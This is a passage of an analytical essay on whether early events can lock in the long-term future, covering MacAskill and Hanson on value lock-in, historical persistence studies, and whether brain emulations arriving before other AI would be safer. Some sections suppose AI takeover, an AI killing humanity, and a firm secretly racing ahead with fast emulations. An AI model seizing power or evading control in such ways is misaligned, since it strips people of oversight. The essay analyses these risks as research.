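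The last way to gain control is to edit oneself. A zealot might choose to become incapable of doubting his religion, or a party member might prove her loyalty by making it permanent. Some edits would be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep that wish. This mechanism is weaker than the others because the same technology would let curious people change faster than anyone can today. It has lasting effects only if the people who make their values permanent also keep their power.

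### Fewer disruptions

Even a ruler with perfectly loyal successors can lose power to an invention, a famine or an invader. MacAskill argues that these disruptions may become rarer too. At technological maturity there would be no important inventions left to upset the existing order. Long before that, better forecasting could prevent blunders, and better engineering could protect people from most floods and diseases.

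Competition between countries and ideologies would largely end if one group gained control of the world. A dictator might still reflect on his values or give up power later, so concentrated power wouldn't completely determine the long-term future. But MacAskill thinks a dictator is less likely to reflect well, because nobody can make him answer an opposing argument.

Stability may not require a single ruler. In a "defence-dominant" world, territory is much easier to hold than to conquer, so even weak groups can survive. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them, but at technological maturity there might be no new methods of attack left to discover. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought paper, gives reasons why star systems might be defence-dominant. They are very far apart, an attacker would struggle to hit precise targets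 across light-years, and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Hanson makes a similar assumption about colonies in his work on interstellar settlement.

If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the first allocation of them could last indefinitely. Under a rule of finders keepers, whoever is most powerful when settlement begins would get most of the universe. An auction would favour whoever is richest. Owners could trade later, but what they ended up with would still depend heavily on what they started with. MacAskill thinks the first allocation could happen soon after AGI arrives. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

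### Lock-in escape velocity

A group doesn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can at first keep power for only ten years. It uses those years to secure another twenty, uses the twenty to secure forty, and so on. He says such a government has reached "lock-in escape velocity". The US Founding Fathers may have reached it without knowing, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI-enforced institutions then preserve some of their liberal ideas.

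Suppose each of these periods is twice as long as the last, and the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each. Seventeen periods would cover more than a million years, and the government would have about a 17% chance of surviving them all. A government with a 10% chance of falling every decade would have almost no chance of lasting even a thousand years. If the risk also halves from one period to the next, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%. So escape velocity can turn a short reign into a very long one, but the government has to keep finding ways to double its security, and a single decade of firm control is little evidence that it can.

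MacAskill expects leaders to try to make their power last. AGI could bring new weapons and persuasive new ideologies, and surveillance set up to deal with these dangers would also protect whoever controlled it. Someone who expected to live for thousands of years would have a selfish reason to hold on to power, even without an ideology to promote.

Timing is important to his argument. He cited Metaculus forecasts that, in August 2025, gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045. In a summary of the essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, will begin within ten years.

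For these reasons, he estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction and AI takeover, so events like the allocation of space or the entrenchment of a government would have to remove at least a sixth of the total variance. He doesn't derive the one-third estimate from a model. A one-third chance of complete lock-in would produce a fall of that size, and so would several milder events that each made some futures less likely.

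### Objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) criticised an earlier version of the argument, from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He complained that the book confuses two processes: an immortal power with stable values taking over the world, and long competition leaving the values that compete best, without anyone taking over.

Hanson argues that immortality alone guarantees neither stable values nor a takeover. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change. Software can too, but it tends to rot. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. Hanson's account of brain emulations, or ems, fits this view. In *Human Legacies*, he expects an em's mind to become less flexible after a career of a century or two, so that it can no longer compete with younger minds and has to retire.

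Finnveden and colleagues reasonably reply that software usually rots because the systems around it change and programmers keep altering it, so an institution that cared enough could store the original and run it unchanged. Their reply about values is weaker, as their own discussion of drift shows. An old AI might interpret an unfamiliar world in ways its makers would have hated, and an institution that kept it from learning might make bad decisions. Those decisions would matter much less if the institution had no rivals, just as fixing customs too early would matter much less for a place without rivals.

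This is why the dispute depends so much on takeover. Hanson thinks only one scenario in MacAskill's book seems even remotely able to produce a takeover, in which a single AI improves itself very suddenly, and he considers it unlikely. The 2025 essay relies less on this scenario, suggesting that a country or coalition might come to dominate, and that treaties or defence-dominance could preserve values even without a dominant power. But MacAskill expects domination because he thinks AI capability will grow so fast that a small lead becomes decisive, and someone who doubts that a single AI could get so far ahead of the rest of the world may also doubt that a single country could.

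A reader of the summary objected that several immortal rulers or AI institutions could have conflicting values. They might fight until one destroyed another, and some might choose to create beings unlike themselves. Natural selection would then continue, and the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. This is a good objection if conquest stays possible. If defenders can always hold what they have, selection can still determine who reaches new territory first, but it can't remove those who already own some. Finnveden and colleagues add that AIs might be equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals, so competition might not favour one set of values over another.

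Aliens could end even a very stable order. Hanson expects that a power which dominated Earth's civilisation would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That is long enough for anyone concerned with the next million years, and Finnveden and colleagues are willing to call values locked in if they last until such a meeting. MacAskill's second condition is harder to meet, because it requires effects to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. Greaves and MacAskill mention that an interstellar civilisation might survive for ten trillion years, which is ten thousand times as long. In that case, values would also have to survive contact with aliens to meet the condition, perhaps behind defensible borders.

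Hanson also warns that attempts to prevent a bad lock-in could cause one. MacAskill's book proposes limiting competition between countries so that humanity has time to reflect before it commits itself. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under a central power strong enough to do this than under open competition. The 2026 paper recommends more modest measures, such as international laws that expire unless countries renew them and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. These carry less risk than a world government, although the ban would still require some means of enforcement.

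### How fast influence fades and how soon lock-in comes

A hypothetical model shows how these disagreements affect the value of acting now. At the start of each century, a lock-in occurs with probability *h* and permanently preserves whatever influence today's events still have. Otherwise, that influence falls to 0.8 of its previous level, the same rate as in the two-state chain, and the process repeats the next century.

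Let *S* be the share of today's influence that we can expect to survive. With probability *h* all of it survives. With probability 1 − *h*, four-fifths of it goes on to the next century, and a share *S* of that survives. So

*S* = *h* + 0.8(1 − *h*)*S*

which gives

*S* = *h* / (1 − 0.8(1 − *h*))

The table compares this with a world in which influence fades by only 2% a century.

| Chance of lock-in each century | Share that survives if influence fades by 20% a century | Share that survives if it fades by 2% a century |
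|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.05 |

How much of a transition's influence lasts depends on how likely lock-in is compared with how fast that influence fades. A 1% chance of lock-in with fast fading preserves about as much influence as a 0.1% chance with slow fading.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that if society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will eventually enter one. Lock-in is likewise certain in the model for any *h* above zero. But if *h* is 0.1% and influence fades by 20% a century, only half a percent of today's influence remains to be preserved. Someone can therefore be sure that civilisation will eventually reach a stable state and still think that the next transition will have little effect on which one.

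Early lock-in also accounts for most of the influence that survives, even when it is unlikely. If *h* is 1%, lock-in has less than a one-in-ten chance of happening within the first ten opportunities, but those cases supply about 90% of the surviving influence. A sceptic therefore needs to be very confident. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that lock-in is impossible and a 10% chance that *h* is 20%, she should still expect nearly 6% of today's influence to survive, which is more than if she were certain that *h* was 1%.

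The model favors MacAskill's view in one way, because lock-in may destroy earlier influence instead of preserving it. If a small group seizes power with values that were not shaped by the previous century's reforms, those reforms have no further effect. The model also measures only how much influence survives, not whether that influence is good.

### Why extinction may not be a special case

Many people who expect most effects to wash out make an exception for human extinction, which seems permanent. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill called it a persistent state "par excellence", because humans would almost certainly not evolve again. MacAskill now emphasises that something else might take our place. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance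 that aliens would settle our part of the universe.

If we treat these as independent chances of one half, our region stays empty only a quarter of the time. Preventing human extinction would then be worth about 75% less than it first seems, provided the replacements would be as good as we are. MacAskill gives the same reduction as an example. Someone who thinks the replacements would be only half as good would reduce the value by 37.5%. Either way, the value of preventing extinction depends partly on how civilisations compare, which a sceptic about long-run effects was supposed to be unable to judge.

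AI takeover raises the same problem. An AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation, so a takeover would change who controls the future. The 2026 paper concludes that thoroughgoing sceptics should aim only for the survival of some civilisation that began with humans. Concern for the long-term future would then give them no reason to work on AI alignment, which many of them consider a priority.

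MacAskill sees no strong reason why someone who judges an AI civilisation worse than a human one should refuse to judge between a world dominated by the United States and one dominated by China. But a sceptic can reasonably be more confident about the comparison with AI, since two human societies share much that an AI might lack. Most of MacAskill's mechanisms show that something could last, but not which early actions would make it better, so his third condition is the hardest to meet. He makes a better case for it when he discusses dictatorship. People who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, so we can predict that preventing a permanent dictatorship would improve the future, even if we know little else about it.

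*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example where both persistence and extinction matter. In it, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If a surviving, free civilisation has a value of 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it.

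That comparison assumes that the authoritarian control never fades. If only a share *S* of its effect survives, accepting gives 100 − 5*S* in the long run, and refusing is better only if *S* is above 0.2. In the model with 20% fading, *S* exceeds 0.2 when the chance of lock-in is above about 5% a century. But if another civilisation would replace ours three-quarters of the time and be just as good, the expected loss from extinction is only a quarter as large. Refusing is then better if *S* is above 0.05, which requires a chance of lock-in above about 1% a century.

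## Evidence from history and evolution on lasting effects

How fast influence fades is partly an empirical question. Economists, historians and biologists have studied whether early events still made a difference decades or centuries later and, in one laboratory, after tens of thousands of generations of bacteria.

### A keyboard from the 1870s

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) gave economists their best-known example of path dependence. Christopher Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics more or less finished the layout we still use. At the start of the 1880s, there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival designs soon eliminated the jamming, and some put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, which are enough to write over 70% of English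 words.

By the mid-1890s, though, the industry was settling on QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which typists developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Firms wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the layout firms already owned. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily retrain, so the makers of rival machines adopted QWERTY.

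David compares this to a version of the Pólya urn with stronger feedback. Suppose the chance that the next ball is red equals the square of red's share divided by the sum of the squares of both shares. If 60% of the balls are red, the next one has a 69% chance of being red. One colour almost certainly ends up with nearly all the balls, whereas in the simple urn the mix can settle at any proportion.

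In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed that chance can decide which of two competing technologies wins, even if every buyer chooses sensibly. In a simplified version of his model, half of all buyers prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. A buyer gets five points of value from choosing her favourite, plus one point for each person who already uses the technology she picks. At first, everyone chooses their favourite. Once A is six users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so every later buyer does too. On average, one technology gets that far ahead after 36 buyers. The losing technology may be the one that would have improved more if everyone had used it.

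In 1990 Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed that this had happened to keyboards. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in the 1930s, paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy of the Navy report, as they describe in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). Fourteen typists went from 32 words a minute to 56 after 83 hours on Dvorak keyboards, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others gained only 28% from more practice on QWERTY. But the experimenters calculated starting and finishing speeds differently for the two groups, which alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to a later investigator, Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the experiment himself.

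That investigator, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the US government in the mid-1950s. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of four-hour sessions on Dvorak to regain their old speeds. After that they improved more slowly than ten matched typists practising on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also found newspaper reports of typing contests in the late 1880s. Non-QWERTY machines had won some of them, so QWERTY had faced real competition.

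Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, replies that three studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found Dvorak typists 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. He argues that a layout with an advantage of that size should win in an ordinary market unless something prevents it. Kay also concludes that QWERTY was about as good a solution to the jamming problem as its designers could have found in 1873. The layout stayed even though the problem soon disappeared. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that the layout was a deliberate creative design, shaped partly by competition and intellectual property, so it may be wrong to call its origin an accident.

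Both sides can be largely right because they are arguing about different things. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, explains that Liebowitz and Margolis are looking for a regrettable outcome that people could have avoided at the time. They give good reasons to doubt that QWERTY is such a case, but an early design can still explain why we have this layout and not another one about as good. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no lock-in to inferior products in laboratory markets, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). However, their subjects would not have lost years of training by switching.

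The QWERTY keyboard is a weak precedent for lasting effects on the far future. It has lasted about 150 years, but if the alternatives are only a few per cent better, early choices may survive competition mainly where they matter little. The keyboard is less informative about choices that competition doesn't test, such as who owns a star system.

### German towns and ancient technology

Attitudes might last longer than machines. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns accused Jews of poisoning wells and murdered them. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth studied 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and between the world wars. Of these, 235 had pogroms during the plague. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely in those towns as in the other 90, and the Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was one and a half times as high.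 Letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, deportations and attacks on synagogues were also more common in the towns that had plague-era pogroms.

The towns were mostly small, and for centuries few outsiders moved in or married into them. Some kept the hostility alive through festivals and passion plays. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a pogrom of 1337 every year until 1968. The link was weaker where people moved and traded more, as in the cities of the Hanseatic League and cities that grew quickly after 1750.

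Although the risk was six times higher in towns with a past pogrom, most of these towns had no attacks on Jews in the 1920s. Voigtländer and Voth count only 38 communities in which people physically attacked Jews before 1933. Even if all 38 had been among the 235 pogrom towns, 84% of those towns would have had no such attack.

Voigtländer and Voth use the pogroms as an indicator of how antisemitic a town already was, so their study doesn't show that the pogroms caused the later violence. If a town council had held back the mob in 1349, it might have saved hundreds of lives without changing the attitudes townspeople passed on to their children.

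Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) looked much further back in *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* They recorded which technologies people had used in the territories of more than 100 present-day countries in 1000 BC, around AD 0 and in AD 1500. They looked for 12 technologies, such as writing and the wheel, at the first two dates and 24 at the third. If several cultures had lived within one country's present borders, they used data for the most advanced one.

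Technology in 1500 predicts income today surprisingly well. Easterly's summary, *Was the poverty of Africa determined in 1000 BC?* (NYU DRI, 2010), attributes 78% of the income gap between sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe to differences that existed in 1500, before the Atlantic slave trade and colonial rule. But Africa's poverty doesn't seem to have been determined as early as 1000 BC. Technology in 1000 BC reliably predicts technology in AD 0, which predicts technology in 1500, but technology in 1000 BC doesn't reliably predict income today.

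We would expect this if influence fades a little at each step. Suppose conditions at each date depend only on those at the date before, with a correlation of 0.6. The correlation is then 0.36 across two steps and about 0.22 across three. The correlation between consecutive dates is strong enough to detect, but the correlation between the first and last dates may be too weak.

The connection with technology in 1500 is also much stronger when Comin and colleagues trace a country's present population back to where its ancestors lived. For the United States, that means giving most weight to Europe's technology in 1500 and much less to North America's. So the advantage moved with people, and where it is found today depends on conquests and migrations after 1500.

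### How much of this is geography

Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in many ways, which makes it easy to find false connections with the past. Suppose a study covers 300 towns in 30 regions, and all the towns in a region are identical. The study really has only 30 observations, so the uncertainty is about 3.2 times what the usual formula gives. A result that seemed to have a one in 16,000 chance of arising by luck would actually have about a one in five chance.

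In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly tested how serious this problem is. He replaced the historical variable in each of 27 persistence studies from leading journals with "spatial noise", random numbers generated so that nearby places get similar values. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real historical variable had. When he replaced the modern outcome with noise instead, the historical variable could often "explain" that too. In a 2020 follow-up covering 25 studies, he added simple controls for geographical trends. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

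Voth discussed the criticism in a 2021 survey of the field, *Persistence – Myth and Mystery*. The most convincing defence of any study is a comparison between close neighbours, since a broad regional trend would affect both. The German study has many such pairs. For instance, Jews were attacked in Göppingen during the plague but not in nearby Kirchheim. Comin and colleagues have only about a hundred countries, so they can't compare neighbours as closely, but they do compare sectors within the same country. They find that a country unusually advanced in one sector tends to stay ahead in that sector, even after they account for its general level of technology. This makes it less likely that something like good national institutions explains the whole pattern.

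Kelly's work is a good reason to give less weight to the estimated size of these effects, and to the many similar studies that lack this kind of comparison. It doesn't show that the past has no lasting influence, because the effects of a town's history may have spread to its neighbours, and removing regional trends would then remove some of the real effect.

### Whether slavery might have survived

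In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, even though nearly the whole world has now adopted it. Slavery had existed in most large agricultural societies, and its critics had rarely demanded that it end everywhere. He traces the successful campaign to a small group of eighteenth-century Quakers, including Benjamin Lay, and draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who thinks the British movement could easily have failed to form.

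The main alternative explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean plantations declined. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were still growing in value when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Britain later paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape have estimated that the campaign against the Atlantic trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years.

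These figures make it hard to believe that Britain acted simply to save money. They don't rule out a broader economic explanation, in which industrial societies come to prefer wage labour and an urban public gains the power to object to slavery. Nazi Germany is evidence against that explanation, because it had an advanced industrial economy and forced millions of people to work in it.

Counting how many countries abolished slavery can't settle the matter, because they didn't do so independently. Britain used treaties and its navy to press other countries to end the slave trade, and campaigners copied one another. If a hundred abolitions came from one movement, they are closer to one independent observation than to a hundred.

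Even if the British movement could easily have failed, another might have succeeded later. Suppose that without it, each century had brought a 20% chance of a successful campaign. Slavery would then have had about an 11% chance of lasting another thousand years. The British failure would have been a catastrophe for the people enslaved in the meantime, but it would probably have made no difference a million years later. It could still matter then if a lasting world order had formed and locked in slavery before another campaign succeeded. If each century also brought a 20% chance of such a lock-in, abolition and lock-in would be equally likely to come first. MacAskill's argument that abolition was contingent therefore fully supports the case for lasting effects only when combined with his argument about future lock-in.

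### Replaying evolution

Historians can't rerun the eighteenth century without the Quakers to see what would have changed. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed the same kind of thought experiment for evolution in *Wonderful Life* (1989), about the strange animals preserved in Canada's Burgess Shale about 500 million years ago. He thought that if we rewound the tape of life to that time and replayed it, different groups would survive, and anything like humans would be unlikely to appear.

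Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, reached the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar forms. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, for example, and Australia's marsupials included a predator that looked much like a wolf. He thinks that organisms have few good ways to survive, so separate lineages repeatedly evolve the same ones, and that something like human intelligence was therefore likely to appear.

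Convergence is good evidence that some features don't depend on the path, but a list of cases where evolution converged doesn't show how often it failed to. The lineages also inherited many of the same genes from shared ancestors, so they are not fully independent trials. A species able to build a technological civilisation, the case that matters most to Conway Morris, has evolved only once.

Bacteria allow an experimental test of path dependence. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Every day researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where the bacteria double about 6.6 times before their food runs out. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later thaw and regrow.

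The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. All of them came to grow faster on glucose, their main food, and their cells became larger. The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, no population evolved the ability to use it. One had done so by about generation 31,500, and that population became much larger. The other eleven still lacked the ability at generation 70,000.

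Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) considered two explanations. The change might have needed one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that worked only in cells that already carried some earlier change. If the first were right, bacteria from any stage of the population's history should be equally likely to evolve the ability again.

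So the researchers thawed samples from different stages and replayed evolution thousands of times. They obtained 17 new citrate users, all from samples frozen at generation 20,000 or later. They found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Some mutation that arose by generation 20,000 had made citrate use much more likely to evolve later.

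This experiment is stronger evidence than any the historians have, because the experimenters could change the starting point and see whether the outcome changed. But the early mutation would fail MacAskill's third condition for persistent path dependence, because nobody watching the flask at generation 20,000 could have predicted its large and lasting effect.

Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich challenged the result in 2016. They grew *E. coli* in conditions where citrate was the main remaining food, and obtained 46 separate citrate-using strains, some within 12 generations and the rest within about 100. The mutations were of the same general kind as those in Lenski's population. They concluded that the long wait was an artefact of how he had run his experiment.

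Their result shows that *E. coli* doesn't need 20,000 generations of preparation to use citrate, but it doesn't contradict the replays, which compared early and late bacteria under the same conditions. Lenski's flasks get fresh glucose every day, so a cell that is slightly able to use citrate gains little. The same cell gains a great deal when citrate is nearly the only food. History mattered much less when selection for citrate use was strong than when it was weak, which supports Hanson's view that strong and simple selection leads to the same outcome from different starting points.

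### From centuries to millions of years

The longest of the human records covers about 3,000 years, and the best covers 600. Suppose a difference between two towns keeps 90% of its size each century. After 600 years, 53% of it remains, but after 10,000 years, less than 0.003% does. Now suppose another difference falls to about half its size in the first few centuries and then stops fading. A historian with 600 years of records could hardly tell the two apart, even though only the second lasts forever. We also can't tell from the fall of every past empire whether later ones will fall, because the causes of collapse may change.

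The genetic code, the set of rules by which cells translate DNA into proteins, is an example of early change followed by extreme stability. Almost all living things have used the same code for more than three billion years. Francis Crick suggested in 1968 that it might be a "frozen accident". Once an organism depended on thousands of proteins, any change to the code would have altered nearly all of them at once and killed the organism. Typists and typewriter makers kept the QWERTY keyboard layout for a similar reason, because neither group could change without the other.

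Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst later compared the genetic code with a million random alternatives and found only one that limited the damage from errors better. So natural selection may have shaped much of the code before it became fixed. The code shows that something can last for billions of years when everything else depends on it, but not that a different code was ever likely to become standard.

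## Whether it matters that brain emulation comes before other machine intelligence

If early events can settle what comes later, it may matter whether brain emulations (ems) or other forms of AI arrive first. Both could do most human work, and a civilisation that lasts long enough will probably be able to build both. Hanson and several people worried about AI have debated since 2008 whether the future would be different if ems came first.

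### Carrying today's institutions forward

In *Human Legacies*, Hanson compares two routes to a world where robots other than ems do nearly all the work. Either these robots replace humans directly, or ems replace humans first and the robots replace ems later. He thinks the route through ems would preserve more of today's world.

Ems could take over existing jobs because they think as humans do, so the first em firms, professions and cities wouldn't need to differ much from ours. Engineers would then look for mostly small changes to em brains that made ems better at those jobs. As they learned how parts of the brain work, they could build useful parts into other robots, which would help those robots fit into the em economy. By the time these robots overtook ems, they might share parts of em minds and work in institutions that had grown out of ours.

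If machine intelligence is built directly, without emulating brains, the robots' costs and abilities might be so unlike a human's that society would reorganise around them. Hanson's best guess is that a robot society would resemble today's largest software systems. Someone who wanted that society to have decentralised security, for example, could promote it in computing now.

Both routes therefore lead to capable robots, but possibly to different institutions. Hanson weakens this contrast by allowing that robots could also replace humans gradually, one job at a time, within existing firms and cities. Computers have displaced workers at a modest and fairly constant rate for decades, even though their power has grown exponentially. So the size of the shock also depends on how quickly the robots improve and how strange they are.

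The speed of em life is another problem for Hanson's argument, since he expects ems to fit a few millennia of history into a few calendar years. In two years, ems running a thousand times faster than humans would live through twenty subjective centuries. If our influence on their institutions faded by 20% each century, only about 1% would remain when the robots took over. If it faded by 2%, about two-thirds would remain. The em route therefore preserves more of today's institutions only if ems change theirs slowly. That is possible, since an em's career could last a century or two.

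### Whether ems would arrive gradually

Hanson also assumed that ems would enter a competitive economy. He expected their makers to start selling copies once an em cost much less than a skilled worker's wages, because the revenue would be irresistible. Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, replied that the makers could instead run copies of their own engineers. By then this would be cheaper than hiring more staff, so their research would be limited by the supply of computers rather than the supply of experts.

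Shulman describes the result with three quantities. Let *s* be the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving ems, *h* the amount of hardware the project has, and *e*(*s*) the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

He concludes that a project with too little hardware would slow almost to a halt, while ten times as much could immediately produce explosive improvement. But in this equation, ten times the hardware only makes every stage ten times as fast. Whether progress accelerates or slows depends on how quickly efficiency rises with knowledge.

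Suppose 5,000 people work for ten years to produce the first cheap em, and a government then gives them enough computers to run five million ems at human speed. Even without further improvements, the ems would match the project's 50,000 researcher-years in under four days. If efficiency rose in proportion to knowledge, the number of ems would double every two and a half days.

If each doubling of efficiency instead requires ten times as much accumulated research, the first doubling takes three weeks, the second three and a half months, the third about 17 months and the fourth seven years. Hanson expected something closer to this, with large gains that are easy to find at first but quickly become hard to find. Even so, the project could improve a great deal before its rivals had a working em.

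The firm would need the computers first. Shulman thinks a government that found out about the technology would seize it under national security laws. If the firm kept the technology secret, it could have fast emulations write music, books and computer games, sell these online anonymously, and spend the profits on research. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives.

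In the comments on Shulman's post, Hanson objected that a firm's own ems aren't cheap to use, because each one it keeps for research is one it can't rent out. The economist James Miller added that a rival expected to make a profit could borrow the money it needed to catch up. Shulman answered that lenders must first believe they will be repaid. If a borrower caused an intelligence explosion, no court could force it to repay.

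Miller's *Billion Dollar Bots* (2008) describes a different start, in which the first em might be a demonstration that runs at a tenth of human speed on rented hardware worth billions of dollars. Everyone would then expect cheap ems within their lifetimes, and governments might spend trillions trying to build them first. The American and Chinese militaries might each take large safety risks for fear that the other would win. Hanson replied that there need not be a race to win.

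Hanson's economics is sound where property is secure and governments mostly leave firms alone. Shulman gives good reasons to doubt that governments would leave firms alone with a technology this powerful. If he is right, ems could arrive as suddenly as any other AI, and existing institutions would have much less chance to adapt. The winners would at least be copies of people, which might make them easier to understand than other machines, but they would not necessarily be kinder.

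### Two dangerous transitions

Even if brain emulations (ems) arrived safely, other AI might follow. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether it would be good for ems to come first. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, lists three reasons to think ems would be safer: we understand how human minds perform, ems would inherit human values, and an em takeoff might be slower.

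Bostrom has doubts about all three. We know much less about how modified ems would behave than unmodified ones, and engineers could design other AI to be understandable. An em might be good enough to earn money without being accurate enough to preserve a person's values, and many humans are not very nice. The takeoff also might not be slower. A slower one might be easier to control, but it would make several rival powers more likely to emerge, which Bostrom considers bad.

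A later transition from ems to other AI would have some advantages over a direct one. The new AI would appear in a world already full of fast minds, so the transition should be less explosive. The difference in ability between the AI and those trying to control it would probably be smaller. The group that first built ems might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without pressure from rivals. Bostrom concludes that ems probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that their effect on the total risk from both transitions is unclear.

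Salamon is more hopeful in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. She agrees that an em society wouldn't last, because ems could design AGI faster than humans could. She lists four lasting outcomes: extinction, totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion and an uncontrolled one. She thinks ems probably improve the odds of reaching a good one. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a country with a similar lead had ems running a thousand times faster than humans, the ems would have four thousand subjective years to work on safety.

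Starting with ems is safer overall only if they reduce the risk from later AI by enough to outweigh the risk of their own arrival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that other AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if it comes first. If ems come first, their arrival carries a 10% risk, and if we survive that, later AI carries a 12% risk. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.88, or 79.2%, so the total risk is 20.8%. The em route is then slightly more dangerous, even though each of its two transitions is much safer than going directly to other AI.

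In general, if other AI arriving first carries risk *r* and the em transition carries risk *a*, the em route is safer only if the later risk is below

(*r* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

With the figures above, this limit is about 11%, so ems would have to cut the danger from later AI almost in half. The limit would rise to about 16% if the em transition carried a 5% risk, and fall to about 6% if it carried a 15% risk.

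Trying to build ems might instead produce brain-like AI. Salamon points out that faster computers, better brain imaging and better models of neurons would help people build either. Suppose ems reduce the later risk to 8%, so that the em route has a total risk of 17.2%, while brain-like AI has a risk of 30%. Trying to put ems first is then worthwhile only if it leads to brain-like AI less than about 22% of the time.

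Writers disagree about how likely such a spillover is. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that AI developers could exploit a partial understanding of the brain long before anyone completed an emulation. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, since it may be possible to copy a brain without learning how its algorithms work. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by only about a day. The estimate is rough and was made with the help of an AI model, but neuroscience does seem to contribute little to current AI progress. The spillover argument was stronger when people had less idea how else to build capable AI.

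The danger may also depend on how the em transition happens. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that ems would probably be safer if they arrived sooner, because slower computers would make their impact more gradual. This fits Shulman's model, in which a large stock of hardware speeds everything up. They suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first ems would then be more numerous. They also think the risk depends heavily on computer security. Ems are comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, and open research makes them safer still. But if computing time is easy to steal, ems are more likely to destabilise relations between countries, and open research may increase the danger.

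The order of arrival could matter even if both routes were equally risky. If ems came first, copies of a few hundred people might design the AI that followed and choose its goals. If other AI came first, a company, a government or the AI itself might make that choice. The difference would last if whoever controlled the AI locked in their values. Without lock-in, competition could eventually erase the difference, unless one route had ended in extinction.

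### What happened to the timetable

In 2016 Hanson expected brain emulations to arrive before other machine intelligence. He thought the computing, scanning and cell models that emulations require would be ready within roughly a century, while other robots would need two to four centuries to do almost all jobs.

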